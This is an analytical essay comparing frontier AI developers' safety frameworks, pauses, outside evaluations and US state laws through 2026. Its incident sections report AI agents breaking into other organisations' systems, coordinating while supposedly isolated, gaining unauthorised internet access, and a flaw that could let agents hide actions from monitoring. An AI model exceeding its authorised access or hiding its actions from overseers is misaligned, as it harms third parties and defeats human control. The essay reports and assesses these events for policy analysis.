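OpenAI's framework still requires safeguards for its most dangerous models, but one reviewer said the updated version "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". If a competitor released, without good safeguards, a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, OpenAI might be able to relax its own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to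 the "critical" threshold for cyber attack.

Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used internally. Reviewers welcomed this, but said the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. They also couldn't tell which body at the company could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

Meta softened its wording too. If every company's rules depend on its competitors' behaviour, the least careful large developer can lower the standard for all of them, though one company's escape clause may be harmless on its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat was particularly damaging and had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because others had treated its policy as a model.

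The new conditions excuse the companies from pausing when it would hurt them, which is the only time a pause commitment is useful. This remains a weakness even though the companies could reply, with some justification, that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one they would break under pressure.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each company would stop only if several others in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify. None defined what would start or end a pause.

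### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September, all three companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The table draws mainly on the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The April date comes from Anadolu Agency.

| Developer | Whose systems | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents about a week later |
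| Anthropic | Three organisations it didn't name | From April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Google | Three companies | May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

The Hugging Face breach is the most serious of these. METR, which investigated it, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Despite this activity, OpenAI did not stop the agents before they reached another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and how far the company's safeguards covered internal evaluations.

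Anthropic's monitoring doesn't look much better. It announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, so it may have searched for them only because of OpenAI's incident. It also took months to find an incident from January. In September Amodei called Anthropic's incidents less severe than OpenAI's, which seems right, but he urged every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

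On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These claims have not yet been tested in court.

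In these incidents, large safety teams and detailed frameworks didn't stop agents from attacking strangers' computers, and the companies often found out late. That doesn't mean the three companies do little safety work. Nobody was hurt, but the same weaknesses in monitoring would be much more dangerous with the models Amodei expects within a year.

### What the companies gave up

The best evidence on the other side is that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down when it cost them something.

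| Company | Action | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models, August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Paused some higher-risk training environments, August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models, September | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not announced |
| Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model, November | At least six weeks |
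| Anthropic | Stopped using new leading models to improve later ones straight away, November | 14 days for each model |

Anthropic's pause of some AI training in August was a sacrifice, and it also showed a change in the company's attitude to pausing. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety rules were followed.

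According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI's second pause came after an agent in a training run got limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI resumed training 11 days later. It used the pause to set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

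OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. No such case is publicly known at Meta. Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI seems to have moved to a newer version fairly quickly, and the decision may have delayed the company by a couple of months.

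OpenAI has also given up some computing power for new monitoring, which Constantin says adds about 20% to its computing costs. But OpenAI had just lost control of 700 agents, so it would also have wanted better monitoring for commercial reasons.

Amodei says he ordered Anthropic's latest delay because he wanted a higher standard of safety, and will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay. Global News reported in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* that the delay had already let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one model and recently paused general release of new leading models. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public.

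Some forecasters think these delays will achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent, and nobody knows how accurate that model is.

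Even so, the measures look small beside Amodei's own argument. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. He recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

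Anthropic fixed thousands of security flaws during this six-week pause, so a pause can do more than delay dangerous models. But Anthropic is still giving safety less weight than it should if the danger is as great as Amodei believes, though six weeks is generous if the danger is much smaller.

KTVU's list of the year's incidents and the other press reports on these pauses mention no comparable pause at Google DeepMind, although Google had three breaches of its own.

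### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei promised this in September, saying they would have access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The result is unflattering for a company that says the industry should slow down, so its publication suggests that METR was free to report what it found.

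OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Between them, the four groups will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, whether monitoring would catch it, and what OpenAI's own tests miss. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

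The access is still much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, the public might therefore never hear the details. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

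OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even the current terms are better than any xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek is known to offer.

### Would stopping alone help?

Amodei thinks Anthropic should slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

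He also believes that a careful company can improve the others by staying in the lead, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, Anthropic asks them to tell those companies which of its safety practices attracted them. He says the companies then usually become more interested in those practices. If Anthropic stopped, it would lose much of this influence and would no longer have the newest models to study.

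The argument about authoritarian states applies better to a pause by the whole American industry than to a pause by one company. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of China. The lead would pass to companies rated a little lower than Anthropic in the Index, which might be bad for safety but wouldn't be a disaster. If all three stopped, the lead would pass to much less careful developers, such as Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese companies.

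Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by trying to stay in the lead, Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

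Lifland gives the strongest reply. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He accepts that a permanent pause by one side could hand China the lead, but he doesn't think this is a good reason to refuse a temporary one.

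The main difficulty with this plan is that failed negotiations could use up much of the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Beijing has also dismissed Amodei's milder proposal. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and if he is right, a 12-month lead wouldn't be enough anyway.

The events of August are some evidence that if one AI company pauses first, others will follow. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Anthropic announced one within two weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had its own breaches to deal with and might have paused anyway. Still, the sequence makes the companies' insistence on stopping only when everyone else does look less reasonable, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

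### The penalty for candour

A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them can easily seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Anthropic found breaches of three organisations in 141,000 test runs. If each came from a single run, that is about one breach per 47,000 runs. Suppose the agents of Halden, the invented developer, misbehaved just as often, but its staff checked only 5,000 runs. They would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Halden could then truthfully say it knew of no breaches, and a newspaper's list of incidents would include Anthropic but not Halden.

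Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. Journalists repeat the admissions, and lawyers can quote them in court, as Virginia did with the instructions xAI had published for Grok. The AI Safety Index rewards openness in its information-sharing grades, but its reviewers also lower grades for known incidents, and they can't do that for incidents nobody has reported. The current edition closed before the summer's breaches, so the next one will be a harder test of how the panel weighs openness against the incidents it reveals.

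This does not mean that more incidents are a good sign. OpenAI would have had to say something about the Hugging Face incident, because the victim had already noticed it. It deserves more credit for disclosing six other cases in September, if nobody else was about to reveal them. Anthropic deserves credit for searching its own records. Google deserves less because it disclosed its breaches only after a newspaper asked, though it may have been planning to do so anyway.

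Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare developers. It is more useful to know who discovered each incident, how long the developer took to notice it and what the developer changed afterwards. Developers that have reported no incidents should say how many of their records they searched and how they searched them.

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. This would reduce the penalty for disclosure, because a company could no longer protect its reputation by keeping quiet about a breach it knew of. The law would also need to require companies to look for breaches, because otherwise they would be legally safest if they never checked their logs.

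## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All the companies and state programmes in the table could probably afford thorough safety tests. They differ widely in what they publish and in who can delay a release. The table uses public evidence up to December 2026, and the resources column is approximate because few of these actors disclose what they spend on AI models. The last column describes how well outsiders can judge the safety effort, so the evidence can be weak even for a careful developer.

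| Actor | Resources | Published framework | Dangerous-capability results | External testing | Who can stop a release | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very large | Yes | Yes, but no recent trials with people | Some; METR has also reviewed internal data | Has a responsible scaling officer; the chief executive has delayed training | Strong |
| OpenAI | Very large | Yes, under revision | Yes, the broadest set | Yes, but finished after broad internal use | Leaders, who can override the safety advisory group | Strong |
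| Google DeepMind | Very large | Yes | Yes, in less detail | Yes, by testers it pays | Unclear | Moderate |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Yes | Yes, but nothing on manipulation | Some | Two named executives | Moderate |
| xAI | Owner SpaceX plans $88.1 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Yes | Partial, nothing on AI research | None described for Grok 4.1 | Nobody named | Moderate |
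| Alibaba Cloud | Very large | None found | Little | Little reported | Unknown | Weak |
| Z.ai | No comparable figure | None found | Little | Little reported | Unknown, but somebody held back GLM-5.3's weights | Weak |
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed | None found | Little | Little reported | Unknown | Weak |
| Mistral | €3 billion raised in September 2026 | None found | Hacking only | Partners attacked Large 4; results not public | Unknown | Moderate |
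| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion raised | None found | No released model | None known | Unknown | Very weak |
| Chinese state | No reliable total | Voluntary national guidance | Some, on companies' models | State-linked bodies test companies' models | Regulators, for public services | Moderate on rules, very weak on the military |
| US military | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in 2026 | Directive on autonomous weapons | None public | Secret, if any | Senior officials, for some weapons | Strong on orders, weak on practice |

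Seven of the ten companies haven't made clear who could stop a release. This is the easiest gap to close, since it takes one paragraph in a public document and reveals nothing that would help attackers or competitors.

The government can also stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. It used an export-control directive rather than a safety law, so other developers can't easily tell what test result would lead to the same order.

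### Five reasons for doing or publishing less

Actors who do little safety work, or publish little of it, usually rely on one or more of five reasons. Each depends on a factual claim, so evidence can count against it.

| Reason | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk is remote | Mistral, and Meta's former chief scientist | Novices using a model get much further towards growing a pathogen than novices using a search engine |
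| Rivals will not wait | Anthropic, OpenAI, the US military | Competitors slow down after one developer does |
| The regulator is responsible | Chinese developers | A model passes every required check and then gives serious help with a weapon |
| Speed protects the nation | The US military, and to some extent Anthropic | Systems fielded early fail so often that commanders withdraw them |
| Openness is itself protective | Meta, Mistral | Someone carries out an attack with a retrained open model after closed models had refused to help |

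Developers that give these reasons may differ in how much testing they have done. One that leaves safety to its regulator may have run every test the law requires without telling the public, while one that thinks the risk is remote may have run none.

Mistral argues that serious dangers are remote and that models should be open, and the second argument depends heavily on the first. The company told Axios that "open, independently scrutinized models" are the check on concentrated power. That is a good argument for open weights if the worst an attacker can do with them is fairly mild, so Mistral needs biology tests to support it.

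Some other combinations are hard to reconcile. Chinese developers that defer to the regulator also release open weights, which no regulator can withdraw. Openness also fits poorly with the pursuit of national advantage, because the Chinese military can download Meta's models as easily as the American military can.

The US military cites both the race and national security as reasons. Anthropic does too, but it can't also claim that the danger is remote, because its chief executive expects severe harm within months. More companies may come to cite national security. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work.

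Some of the observations in the table have partly happened. The break-ins of 2026 count against the view that loss of control is science fiction, though they are not evidence about biology. Anthropic paused some training soon after OpenAI did in August, which is weak evidence against the claim that rivals never wait. The national security argument is the hardest to test because the relevant failures are mostly secret. Outsiders should therefore be less willing to accept it on trust, particularly since the Commerce Department evidently thought one fast release had made the country less safe.

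Safe Superintelligence says it doesn't publish its safety research because doing so would reveal how to build capable models. xAI has given no public reason for the gaps in its testing.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in those states anyway.

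The three laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue in its amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

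A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
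|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large developers need a public framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, naming major owners | Every year from 2027, naming major owners |
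| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must follow its framework and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

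Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can do this in a system card. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

Risks from internal use get less publicity. Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, but the public has no right to see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the written record could be used against the developer later. This argument may be too optimistic about a company that expects nobody to examine the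 record.

New York's main addition is a dedicated office. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places the office within the state's financial regulator and lets it write new rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

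Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require independent audits of these developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners had also wanted audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included the requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported.

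The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its policies, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Such an audit could resolve several of the unknowns about who can stop a release.

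### Where the state laws stop

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or bans the release of a model for being too dangerous. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, which is easier to follow if it is vague.

The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the break-in under it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring and so increased the risk of catastrophe.

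Several well-resourced actors escape the laws' main duties. Safe Superintelligence presumably has too little revenue for them to apply. Mistral's Large 4 is probably below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because its 3,800 chips would need about ten months to reach it at a plausible speed. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the laws do little about the military's own use of AI. A Chinese developer could be covered if its model was large enough, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine in China.

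California may close some of these gaps. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the statute's definitions, and the statute requires it to ensure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. A test that counted money raised as well as revenue would cover Safe Superintelligence.

### Did companies publish more as the deadlines approached?

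The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. Anthropic released its California compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). It was the first major developer to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

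Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, before any of these laws applied, so the laws don't explain why the frameworks exist. Meta published its first in the month of the Seoul deadline. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice. The law made it a duty and may have made the documents longer.

It is less clear that the law made them better. The law requires xAI to describe its internal governance, but reviewers who saw evidence up to June 2026, five months after it took effect, still found nobody with defined authority over releases. xAI might argue that a general description is enough, and no court has ruled on whether it is.

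California's law may even have discouraged strong promises. Since January, the state has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which would give a company's lawyers good reason to remove a promise it might not keep. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February, and Meta softened its wording in April. But competition explains the retreat at least as well, and the fine is tiny for these companies, given that Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 averages about $1 million every four minutes.

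Companies' attitudes to these laws roughly match their ratings. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while xAI took no public position on it. Meta opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups and wanted federal law to override state rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). These positions are only modest evidence of how much each company cares about safety. If Anthropic already does most of what a law requires, it gives up little by supporting the law, which may burden a competitor that does less.

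### What else could explain the differences

Anthropic and xAI make the most useful comparison. Both are well funded and subject to the same state laws, both build models good enough to be in the AI Safety Index, and both have leaders who say AI could be catastrophic. Yet their scores are 2.01 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and these similarities mean that none of those factors can explain much of the gap. The most likely explanation is how each company organises its safety work, including whom it hires and whether those people can delay a launch. This is also one of the hardest things for outsiders to see.

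Commercial pressure probably helps explain why several companies weakened their pause commitments, since they compete for the same customers. It explains less well why some publish so much more than others. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product to sell yet publishes almost nothing. xAI ignored the Index's survey while its owner was preparing to sell shares, but Anthropic announced a costly training delay 11 days after its own listing.

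Distance from the leading edge fits the differences somewhat better, because the three top-rated companies also build the most capable models. They have more dangerous abilities to look for and more staff to look for them. But Thinking Machines trails the leaders and still gave four outside groups early access to Inkling, while Moonshot is not far behind the leaders and had published no full set of dangerous-capability tests by September.

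The link between leaders' beliefs and their companies' safety work is similarly mixed. Mistral's chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction, and Mistral came last. Meta's score rose after its best-known sceptic of such risks left. But Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever have well-documented fears about AI, and their companies have published little or nothing to match them. Belief in the danger may make safety work more likely without guaranteeing it.

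There are too few cases to separate the four explanations much further. Simplified to yes or no, they can combine in 16 ways, but the Index grades only nine companies, so at least seven combinations have no example. The top three companies are also similar, since all are American, near the leading edge, and run by chief executives who talk about serious danger. Meta's improvement doesn't show which explanation accounts for it, because the company's leadership, legal duties and model strength all changed within about a year. Any pattern among governments would mean little, because there are only two state programmes and both are largely secret.

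### A worked judgement

Halden, the invented developer, now has a safety framework. In it, the company promises to test every major model before release for the ability to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and for the risk of loss of control. In September it launches a new model without publishing any test results. Its head of safety and her deputy both left during the summer, and neither has said why.

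Halden deserves a little credit for the framework, because somebody there thought about the dangers and outsiders can now compare what Halden does with what it promised. But Halden has not shown that it kept the promise, so the framework can't replace the missing results.

Halden's silence counts against it more if the law required it to publish. If its revenue and computing power put it within California's rules for large developers, it had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results at launch. Publishing nothing would then look like a breach, which is much stronger evidence against it than ordinary secrecy. If Halden is too small for those rules, its silence is legal, though it has still disclosed less than several smaller companies.

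The departures are a reason for concern, but not proof that managers overruled anyone. If each of the two had a 20% chance of leaving in any given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of both leaving in that year would be only about 4%. A shared cause is therefore likely, but it could be a dispute over the new model or a plan to start a company together. Their public silence is weak evidence either way, because they may have signed non-disparagement agreements. California's law bars developers from using contracts to prevent safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, but it doesn't protect staff who talk to newspapers.

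Halden's safety effort can fairly be called unproven and somewhat suspect. But this evidence is not enough to conclude that Halden ran no tests, that its model is dangerous or that its two safety leads resigned in protest.

The document that would change this verdict most is the dated risk assessment that Halden's staff gave to whoever approved the launch, with the decision attached. If it contained thorough tests and the safety leads' agreement, most of the suspicion would disappear, and Halden's fault would be poor disclosure. If the tests were missing, or a manager had refused the leads' request for a delay, the verdict would become neglect. A resignation letter would give only one person's account, and a system card published in December might describe tests that Halden ran after the launch. Halden is unlikely to publish the assessment voluntarily, but from 2028 an Illinois auditor could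 ask to see it.
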